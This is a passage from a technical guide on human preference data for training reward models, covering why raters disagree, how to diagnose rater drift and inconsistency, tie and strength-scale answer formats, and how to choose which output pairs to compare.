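Fisher information describes the error in absolute terms, while finding the better output depends on how large the error is compared with the gap. After 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.20 for the close pair and 0.31 for the lopsided one. The close pair's error is smaller, but it is as large as the gap itself, so there is still about a 16% chance that the estimate will favor the wrong output. The error of 0.31 hardly matters when the gap is 2. Xing proves that, whatever the method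 of analysis, the number of labels needed to find the better output grows with one over the square of the gap when the gap is small.

A single label carries almost no information about the size of a gap, because a rater may pick output A for a small advantage or a huge one. In the experiment with tilted bars, one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Estimates of size come from combining many labels.

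A reward model combines labels from different pairs to learn how much various features of an output matter. It can learn from a pair only about features on which the two outputs differ. In the formula Shen and colleagues use, the information from a pair is *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the squared difference in features.

Suppose that quality depends on one feature, such as the number of correct facts, and that each unit of it adds 1 to the score. The label for a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 then carries about one fortieth as much information about the feature's importance as the label for a pair whose scores differ by 2. Labels are most informative when the scores differ by about 2.4, where 92% of raters prefer the better output.

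With many features, a pair can be close in quality and still be very useful for training the reward model. In the wedding-dress example, the raters' choices show how they weigh coverage against accuracy. Two nearly identical summaries would also divide the raters, but the reward model would learn very little from them. Shen and colleagues found that selecting pairs by both criteria produced better reward models than selecting those closest to an even split, although they used another reward model in place of human raters.

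### What the formulas assume

The calculations assume that all raters share one scale of quality and differ only through random error. Suppose instead that 70% of raters always prefer output A and 30% always prefer B. Two randomly chosen raters still agree 58% of the time, the same rate as if every rater had a 70% chance of choosing A. A reward model that isn't given the rater's identity can still be at most 70% accurate.

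When raters disagree because their tastes differ, neither output is better for everyone, and collecting more labels only measures how many people hold each view. A model given each rater's taste could predict every label. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), which had professional designers compare AI-generated designs, points out that random answers, a weak shared preference and groups with incompatible tastes can all produce similar levels of disagreement.

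The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one set of scores can explain the choices in every pair. That assumption can fail if some differences are easier to see than others. In an example from Xing, output A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is obvious. The majority is right about every pair. Yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank B first, because B's large win over C raises its score more than A's two narrow wins raise A's.

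Xing tested this assumption on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models and found that no single set of scores fully explains them. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, as when model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a single set of scores still describes these votes well. The votes combine many prompts and voters, which can create circular results even if each voter is consistent.

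The formulas assume that raters make errors independently. If all the raters tend to favor longer answers, they will agree more often than the quality gap predicts, and their agreement will partly reflect length. Collecting more labels won't remove this bias, because all the raters share it.

Lee calculates how many more judgments are needed when they are even weakly correlated. At a 55% win rate, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the number needed from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because even an unlimited supply of such judgments provides only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. These figures assume the worst case, in which every judgment is correlated with every other. Lee found no sign of correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, where almost every vote on a given pair of models used a different prompt. A small team of raters who work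 from the same instructions is more likely to share errors.

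## Finding out why raters disagree on a pair

A split vote doesn't show that a pair is close. In the early batch from the example above, two raters split on 21% of the pairs with a quality gap of 2, compared with half of those with a gap of 0.2. But the batch contains so many more pairs with a gap of 2 that each group accounts for about a third of the split votes.

Those figures allow only for random error. Raters also disagree because they have different preferences, because one of them is careless, or because their standards have changed. The right response depends on the cause. Collecting more labels will usually correct a chance mistake, but it won't resolve a difference in taste, and better instructions won't help raters choose between two equally good outputs.

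| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are about equally good | Raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other | Repeat the pair with the same raters, in both orders |
| One output is better, but some raters missed the reason | Raters agree once someone points the reason out | Let raters discuss the pair, or bring in an expert |
| Raters want different things | Each rater sticks to an answer, but the answers differ | Repeat the pair, add raters, and ask for reasons |
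| A rater is careless | One rater gets easy pairs wrong or favors one side of the screen | Repeat pairs, swap the order, and mix in pairs with an obvious answer |
| Standards have moved | Raters reject outputs they used to accept, but still prefer the same ones | Have raters judge old pairs again |

### Taste and unclear prompts

Most public datasets give one label per pair, which hides any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained each rater's answers for two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of outputs and could call a tie or say that one output was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each output from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference between a rater's two scores as a preference.

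Raters preferred different outputs in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs for which every rater reported a tie or a slight preference, so many of the closest pairs are not counted.

Zhang and colleagues then examined samples of the split pairs by hand and sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

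| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several reasonable meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
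| Refusals | One output complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both outputs refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one output listed factors to consider in 356 words and the other answered in 53, and neither output is a mistake.

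Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from errors. The evidence is fairly good but not precise. When three of the researchers categorized the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Two outputs can also differ in length even when raters disagreed about them for another reason.

Small differences in reward model scores did not identify the pairs that divided raters when Zhang and colleagues tested models built on Llama 3 8B. One model, trained on the majority's choice for each MultiPref pair, gave the higher-scoring output an average probability of 0.79 of being preferred when raters agreed on a winner and 0.80 when they were divided. The average was lower, at 0.66, when most raters had called a tie. Training on every rater's label lowered the first two averages to 0.67 and 0.66 but did not separate the two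 groups any better.

The researchers also measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that divided raters as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would get this right half the time. Standard reward models, including two leading public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. This is probably because a reward model bases its scores only on the outputs, and a long, detailed answer gets a high score whether or not some people would find it tiresome.

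Models that predict a spread of scores for each output did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but that is still too low to replace a second rater. An AI judge had the same weakness as the standard reward models. It named a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed (74%) as in those where they agreed (73%).

### Mistakes

Reward models are more useful for finding wrong labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight highly ranked reward models to score the pairs in a widely used Anthropic dataset. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs, four to seven on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%.

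The researchers then took 40 pairs from each of these groups and asked three people to label them again and explain their answers. These raters could also label both outputs good or both bad. The researchers used the explanations to identify six sources of unreliable labels. The table shows how common each was among three sets of problem pairs.

| Source | No reward model agreed with the label | New raters called both outputs bad | New raters disagreed with each other |
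|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both outputs | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both outputs | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one mislabeled pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The output marked as better suggests talking with the dog to find out what it needs, and the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. Someone probably pressed the wrong button or didn't read the outputs.

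The 64% covers only pairs, out of a sample of 40, for which the new raters' majority also opposed the original label, so it doesn't mean that most disputed labels are wrong. When the new raters disagreed among themselves, wrong labels explained 2% of cases. The most common source of disagreement was a difference in thresholds, where raters saw the same faults but one called both outputs bad and another still picked a winner. Experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

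Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck any label that conflicts with every reward model's ranking, and assigning extra raters to pairs where the models' rankings differ. This takes little extra work, but reward models can share a bias, such as one toward long answers, so a person should recheck a label that conflicts with all of them before anyone changes it.

### Asking the same rater again

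Taste and random error can produce the same split between raters, but they differ when a rater sees the pair a second time. Suppose that each rater *i* has a probability $p_i$ of choosing output A. Let *S* be how often raters repeat their own answer and *B* how often two different raters agree. If all the answers are independent, then

$$S - B = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where Var is the variance between raters. If every rater has the same probability, the variance is zero, and raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. In the earlier example of raters with fixed tastes, split 70 to 30, two raters agree 58% of the time, but each of them repeats the same answer every time. The difference of 42 percentage points comes entirely from taste.

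Raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so a developer should wait some time before asking them to judge the same pair again. Abercrombie et al. (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language-labeling tasks. The only direct test on preference pairs cited here is a small one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people chose the same output again in 68% of 75 comparisons after three days, which is no higher than the agreement between different raters in many projects.

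Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. Each rater probably had their own stable idea of what makes two texts similar overall.

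Swapping the order of the two outputs helps find raters who choose by position. Position usually has a small effect on human raters. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favored the second output by 5.1 percentage points, and some of that may be because stronger models wrote more of the second outputs. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of comparisons with the order flipped, and human raters were over 90% consistent on average.

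One changed answer after a swap doesn't prove carelessness, because position matters most when there is little else to choose by. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) shows that GPT-4, used as a judge, contradicted itself more often after a swap when the two outputs' scores were closer. Picking the left-hand output in 70% of all pairs is stronger evidence of carelessness if the developer has shuffled the order.

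### How much inconsistent raters change the labels

Some answers change because the rater had no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the AI, scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these exchanges gave people no plausible basis for a preference, and that another 32% could reasonably be judged in more than one way.

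The same paper also reports that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of single prompts from 0 to 100. The figure doesn't measure how often labels on preference pairs would change.

To test how rater consistency affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 17 changes are about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The published figure of 18.6% is close only to the two counts combined, which suggests that it includes both. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a prompt that divides raters evenly can get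 a different majority from any new group of five.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. A rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious privacy violations could therefore count as inconsistent. The more consistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, so removing the others makes the labels stricter and possibly less noisy. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

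Their practical advice doesn't depend on the 18.6%. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in another session. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a rater who is consistent 80% of the time is about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters.

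Repeating a pair won't catch raters who consistently misunderstand the instructions. One person may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting", and each will repeat their earlier answers. The developer has to ask them what they were looking for. Raters' understanding can also shift as they gain experience, as *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) points out, so a changed answer may mean the rater has learned something.

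### More raters, discussion and experts

Adding raters helps to distinguish a wide quality gap from a narrow one, but a handful isn't enough to be sure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, at least four of five new raters will choose the same output 89% of the time if the gap is 2, and still 39% of the time if it is 0.2.

Equal scores don't prove that two outputs are equally good either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters consistently preferred one output in 45.5% of the pairs whose outputs had the same helpfulness score. A five-point scale is too coarse to show every difference that people notice when they see two outputs side by side.

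Discussion can reveal a difference that some raters missed. If one rater points out a wrong date and the others change their votes, the pair wasn't close in quality. If everyone understands the reasons and still disagrees, the cause is more likely to be taste. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) found that discussion can make answers more accurate, but whether a group resolves a case depends partly on why its members disagreed and how well they discuss it. The developer should record each rater's vote and reasons before the discussion, since raters may also change their votes just to go along with a confident colleague.

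In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using a tool that measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. For the 10% of items that individuals found most ambiguous, adding context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

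Giving extra context for every item increased disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%. Raters who know more about an item may become surer of opposite views. A developer who tries these remedies should leave some split pairs without them for comparison, because the most disputed items tend to look less disputed when measured again.

An expert is most useful when the answer can be checked, because an expert can find a bug or a false claim that several raters overlooked. An expert's view on how long an answer about necklaces should be is just another preference. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a task with two labels, "consistent" and "inconsistent", on which crowd workers agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance. Even their unanimous answers were unreliable, since 37.9% of the examples they all called consistent were inconsistent according to both the original and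 the corrected labels.

### Standards that move

Raters may also change over months in ways that repeating a comparison a few days later won't show. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Chatbot Arena votes on models that never changed. These were dated versions that companies present as fixed and models whose published weights stayed the same. People cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

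The researchers compared votes on the same two models over time. The changes below are in percentage points per month.

| Vote | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer is better | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

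Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they chose one in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often in August as in January. "Both are bad" votes became more common in all fourteen pairs of models that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A narrowing quality gap would instead move the stronger model's share toward 50% and probably increase ties. Less attentive voters would also move that share toward 50%. The share fell during 2023, when there were few votes and few models, but it was flat in 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes.

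The prompts changed while the models stayed the same, so Chen and colleagues checked whether people had started asking harder questions. Adjusting for a prompt's language, subject, difficulty, length and number of turns reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month. These checks are helpful but not conclusive, because the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes and the data don't include the prompts.

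Companies might also have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model. The rise was 1.41 points a month for dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 2.12 for models with published weights. The rise also appeared between changes to the website, at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

The best evidence that people became harsher comes from following individual voters, whom the site identifies by network address. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. It rose by 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they arrived.

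Chen and colleagues argue that people judge an answer against the AI they are used to. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison didn't make voters harsher, which suggests that this standard shifts slowly. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the site's votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although models had improved enough that a typical later one would be expected to score 78% against a typical early one. The data can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become quicker to notice flaws.

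Shifts in what raters consider acceptable can lower agreement even when everyone prefers the same output. Suppose all raters think A is better than B and would always agree if they had to choose one, but each has a 15.5% chance of rejecting both. Two raters then give the same answer 74% of the time. If the chance of rejection rises to 23.3%, their agreement falls to 64%.

### Old pairs as a reference

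A developer can separate changes in the raters from changes in the outputs by keeping a set of old pairs and mixing them, unmarked, into each new batch. The prompts and outputs in these pairs stay the same, so any lasting change in the raters' answers must come from the raters, the instructions or the interface. This is a stricter test than the one on Chatbot Arena, where people wrote new prompts each time.

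If agreement falls on the new pairs but not on the old ones, the new pairs are harder to judge, perhaps because they are closer in quality, longer or more a matter of taste. If raters still choose the same winners among the old pairs but reject both outputs more often, their standards have risen. If they no longer agree on the old winners, they have become less careful, less discerning or more divided in what they want.

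Old pairs can also correct for the change. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 unchanged models with many votes, and 17 of them seemed to be getting worse. Across all 18, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. They then estimated each month's change from pairs that didn't include the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. The reference set should include pairs with both wide and narrow quality gaps, because raters may still get obvious pairs right after they have stopped reading closely enough to judge close ones.

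### Diagnosing a batch

Suppose eight raters agreed on 70% of pairs in one batch, and agreement fell to 58% in the next. Two new raters had joined the original eight for the second batch. Two randomly chosen raters labeled each pair, and they had to choose a winner and say whether it was good enough to send to a user. The developer had mixed in 500 pairs from the old batch and asked every rater to judge 40 pairs twice, with the two outputs swapped the second time.

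| | Old batch | Old pairs, rated again | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters agree with each other | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| The eight returning raters agree with each other | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| Returning raters repeat their own answers | 74% | not measured | 72% |

Agreement on the old pairs fell by 8 points even though the outputs were identical, so most of the 12-point drop comes from the raters. The returning raters still agree on 70% of the old pairs, which suggests that the newcomers caused the drop. Both newcomers repeated their own answers only about half the time and missed several obvious winners. At least one newcomer was a rater on 38% of the pairs. If the newcomers answered at random, agreement on those pairs would be 50%, enough to lower the overall rate from 70% to 62%.

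Without the newcomers, agreement is still 7 points lower on the new pairs than on the old ones. The returning raters have become more divided over what they want from these outputs. They repeat their own answers almost as often as before, but the gap between that rate and their agreement with each other has grown from 4 points to 9. If the drop were mainly due to the outputs being closer in quality, these raters should also contradict themselves more.

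The developer then reads the raters' reasons for 60 new pairs on which returning raters split. In 35, one rater wanted a short answer and the other wanted more detail. In nine, an expert finds a factual error that one rater missed. In the remaining 16, nobody can give a strong reason for either choice, and the two outputs are probably close in quality.

The returning raters mostly choose the same winners in the old pairs as before, but they now call the winner good enough in only 77% of those pairs, down from 85%. Their standards have risen, which doesn't affect agreement on forced choices, but the developer has to allow for the drop of about 8 points when comparing how many outputs were good enough in each batch.

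The developer should find out whether the newcomers misunderstood the task, and have someone else relabel their pairs. Raters need a rule about length, unless the developer wants to record that users' tastes differ. They also need reference material for factual prompts. More labels per pair would mainly help with the 16 close pairs, and even for those it could take hundreds of votes to find a winner.

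## Choosing which outputs to compare and which answers to allow

Once a developer knows why raters disagree, they can change which answers raters may give and which pairs raters see in the next batch. The allowed answers affect how much of a rater's opinion about a close pair reaches the training data. Choosing different pairs can make outputs easier to tell apart, but it may also fill the data with outputs unlike those the policy produces.

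### Forced choices and ties

| Answer form | What it records about a close pair | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A winner, sometimes picked almost at random | Whether the rater saw a real difference |
| Forced choice with a strength scale | A winner and how large its advantage seemed | Whether a weak preference means a small difference or an unsure rater |
| Tie button | That the rater saw no difference worth acting on | Any slight leaning |
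| Separate "tie" and "both are bad" buttons | Also whether the outputs were acceptable | Which of two bad outputs was less bad |
| "Can't tell" button | That the rater was unable to judge the pair | Any evidence about which output is better |

Whether a tie button helps depends on how raters would vote without one. Suppose that 30% of raters would call a close pair a tie, and that 55% of the others choose the better output. If the first group would also choose the better output 55% of the time when forced to pick, a tie button removes 30% of the useful votes, and the developer needs about 43% more raters with the button than without it to find the better output. If the first group would pick at random, their forced votes add only noise, and the developer needs about 43% more raters without the button.

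Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* often preferred one of two outputs that had the same helpfulness score, so raters have a preference in at least some apparent ties. A developer can record both the tie and the preference by letting raters call a tie and then asking which output they would pick if they had to. The developer can ignore these second answers if they match other raters' choices no more often than chance.

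In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor who can't choose between the first two answers can keep chatting with both models until there is a winner. Most people don't seem to do this, since the average conversation has only 1.3 turns.

### Why a tie button can lower agreement and raise kappa

Suppose two raters judge 300 pairs and can call a tie.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
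| Both choose the same winner | 110 |
| Both call a tie | 40 |
| One calls a tie and the other chooses a winner | 100 |
| They choose opposite winners | 50 |

The raters give the same answer on 150 pairs, or 50%. Each calls a tie 30% of the time and chooses each side 35% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30², or 0.335. Kappa is (0.50 − 0.335)/(1 − 0.335), or about 0.25.

If the developer removes the tie button and the raters toss a coin whenever they would have used it, they will agree on half of the 40 pairs that both called a tie and half of the 100 that only one did. Adding the 110 pairs on which they already chose the same winner gives 180, or 60%. Chance agreement is now 0.5, so kappa is 0.20. Raw agreement rises by 10 points and kappa falls, although neither rater has changed their mind about any pair.

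A tie button can also lower kappa by giving raters something new to disagree about. One rater may call a tie whenever two outputs are similar, while another does so only when they are almost identical.

The agreement rates in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) depend heavily on how ties are counted, as do those of Hwang and colleagues. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of outputs from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. The students chose the first output in 43% of cases, the second in 37%, and neither in 20%. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs. On 22%, one had no preference and the other chose a winner, and on 19% they chose opposite winners.

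When one rater chooses a tie and the other picks a winner, the case can count as disagreement, half agreement or full agreement. The agreement rate is 59%, 70% or 81%, respectively. Kappa is about 0.36 if these cases count as disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* reports that raters comparing the model's answers agreed 73% of the time, using the half-credit rule. The comparable figure from the student data is 70%, not 59%.

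Raters also disagree when they score outputs one at a time. The same students gave each output a score from 1 to 5, and Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the scores. Students agreed on 54% of these derived preferences, with a kappa of 0.38. Only about a quarter of the items most disputed under one method were also among the most disputed under the other, so a single disagreement under either method is weak evidence that a pair is close in quality.

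### "Both are bad" and "can't tell"

Preferences alone can't show whether either output was good. A "both are bad" button adds that information, but voters on Chatbot Arena who press it don't choose a winner. Two answers to a medical question can both be wrong while only one is dangerous, and the reward model should learn to score the dangerous one lower. It is better to ask raters to pick a winner first and then ask whether it is acceptable.

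If raters have only a tie button, they may press it either because the outputs seem equal or because they can't see what the difference is. A "can't tell" button separates these cases. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to press "tie" if two clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to judge. For a task in which a simulated robot had to balance a pendulum, they told contractors to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", where it was off the side of the screen.

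Raters can also use a "can't tell" button to avoid a hard decision. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors who judged Atari games to use it only if they were truly confused. Nakano and colleagues let raters flag questions that made no sense or shouldn't be answered, and skip the rest of the comparison. They removed the flags toward the end of the project because they thought raters overused them. Discarding every "can't tell" pair removes the comparisons that need more expertise from the data. Developers can keep these comparisons by sending them to a specialist.

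Instructions can also settle some ties in advance. Contractors comparing two hopping robots were told to prefer the one that moved farther to the right and, if both had moved about equally far, the one whose center was higher. Such a rule raises agreement, but the reward model also learns it. If raters must choose the shorter of two equally good answers, the reward model will learn to favor short answers, which is useful only if the developer wants them.

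### How strongly raters prefer an output

A strength scale lets raters choose a winner and distinguish a slight advantage from a large one. Nakano and colleagues offered five answers, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". For training, they merged "much better" with "better", so the reward model learned only from wins, losses and ties. For Llama 3, Meta kept Llama 2's four-level scale but renamed the lowest level "marginally better", removing the reference to being unsure.

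If strong preferences are more reliable than slight ones, raters should repeat them more often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests this with people who compared two answers to their own past questions. A model wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about the person and one without. Ten people judged pairs again after three days, and they repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

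| First answer | Chose the same output again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

The difference of 15 percentage points is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. Having only ten people makes it even less certain. Even the strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

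The scale included "about the same", and a person who moved there from "slightly better" no longer preferred the same output, although they had hardly changed their mind. The 58.6% therefore doesn't mean that slight preferences are almost random. The table also leaves out pairs that people first called "about the same", so it can't show how stable ties are.

The researchers had already tried to avoid close pairs by having an AI model pick, for each participant, the 15 out of 100 pairs with the largest relevant differences. Participants still called 18% of the 821 pairs about the same, and the researchers kept only 291 as clear preferences. Outputs that look very different can still be about equally useful to the reader.

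### Outputs from different models

Outputs that vary more in quality are easier to tell apart. In the example of normally distributed scores from Sun and colleagues, raters choose the better output 67% of the time when the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1, 78% when it is 2, and 84% when it is about 3.2. (The paper gives these figures for the spread of individual scores, but they fit the spread of the difference between two.)

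Raising the temperature or taking the two outputs from different models gives more variation. Meta used two models for each prompt for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the Llama 3 models could differ in their training data and methods. The pairs in WebGPT also came from a mixture of models, because Nakano and colleagues had collected many comparisons to evaluate different versions and didn't want to waste them.

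When the compared answers come from different models, the reward model may learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is good. Suppose model A wins 80% of its comparisons with model B and nearly always uses headings, while B never does. A reward model that only rewards headings will be right about 80% of the time on these pairs, but it won't help choose between two answers from the current policy that both have headings.

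Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, tested what happens when training pairs come from a model other than the policy. They trained three reward models on pairs of answers to medical questions, rated by GPT-4.1, then trained the same small policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, against each one. The table shows how often each trained policy beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the starting policy, and how each scored on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts.

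| Source of the reward model's pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Replacing the policy's own outputs with better ones made the training data worse. Adding the better outputs to the policy's pairs raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1, which was also the judge, happened to favor. They also note that other projects have trained good reward models on outputs from other models, but with far more data.

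The experiment is a limited test of artificially distinct pairs because both outputs in a pair came from the same model. It shows the effect of unfamiliar outputs, not of wider gaps between the outputs being compared. The combined set also had twice as many pairs. Still, the results are a good reason to keep a large share of pairs from the current policy in every batch and to use other models' outputs to supplement them.

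### The best and worst of several samples

A developer can also widen the quality gap using only the policy's own outputs. The policy generates ten outputs for a prompt, the previous round's reward model scores them, and raters compare the highest-scoring output with the lowest. If scores are normally distributed and the reward model is perfect, the average gap is 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for two random outputs. If the reward model's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the highest-scoring output is still better than the lowest by an average of 1.5 standard deviations.

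This method depends on a reward model that may be wrong, but when raters prefer the output it ranked last, they correct a large error. A more serious problem is that raters never compare two good outputs. The reward model is therefore trained to reject the policy's worst answers but not to choose between its best ones, and that choice matters more as the policy improves.

Christiano and colleagues instead trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a crude approximation and say it would be better to choose pairs by how much labeling them is likely to improve the reward model.

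Chatbot Arena is designed to rank models, so it deliberately collects more votes on models of similar strength, whose order is hardest to determine. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, estimating win rates to a given precision took 6,800 votes when pairs of models were chosen at random and 4,400 when they were chosen by how much another vote would reduce uncertainty. A developer who trains a reward model on these votes will therefore get more close pairs than random matching would have produced.

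### Edited outputs

For some Llama 3 prompts, Meta's raters improved the output they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. This gave Meta three ranked outputs instead of two, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Suppose both answers to a history question give the wrong date for a treaty, and the rater prefers the first because it is clearer. The reward model learns nothing about the date from that label. If the rater then corrects the date in the first answer, the original and edited versions form a new pair that differs only in that fact, so the model can learn what was wrong. The pair is also easy to judge because the answers are otherwise the same. Comparisons between related models on Chatbot Arena may be easy to judge for a similar reason, since their answers may differ little.

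An edited output may be worse than the original, because the rater who edited it can introduce a mistake or make a change that others dislike. Raters are poor judges of their own edits, so a developer can check by showing other raters a sample of edited and original outputs without saying which is which. If they prefer the edited version only 60% of the time, labeling it the winner in every pair overstates how much people prefer it.

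Human edits can also differ in style from the policy's own outputs. If editors write shorter sentences, for example, the reward model may learn to reward short sentences. This risk is lower when the policy revises its own output in response to feedback, because the revision is closer to its usual style.

### Harder prompts

A strong policy answers easy prompts well every time, which leaves raters little to choose between. As Llama 3 improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the model was weak.

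Chiang and colleagues show how much prompts can matter. They compared GPT-4 with a Llama 2 model on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a later version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Programming games in Python | 97% |
| Multithreading in C and C++ | 87% |
| Writing poetry | 67% |
| Planning trips | 58% |
| Recommending movies | 53% |

With 30 prompts per topic, the lower figures have a margin of error of about 18 points, but the difference between programming and movies is much larger.

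For two outputs from one policy, the best prompts are neither the easiest nor the hardest. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one of two samples is correct is

$$2q(1-q)$$

If two answers are sampled independently from the policy, the chance that exactly one is right is 50% when the policy is right half the time, 18% when it is right 90% or 10% of the time, and 2% when it is right 99% of the time. Prompts that the policy gets right about half the time therefore produce the most pairs with a clear winner.

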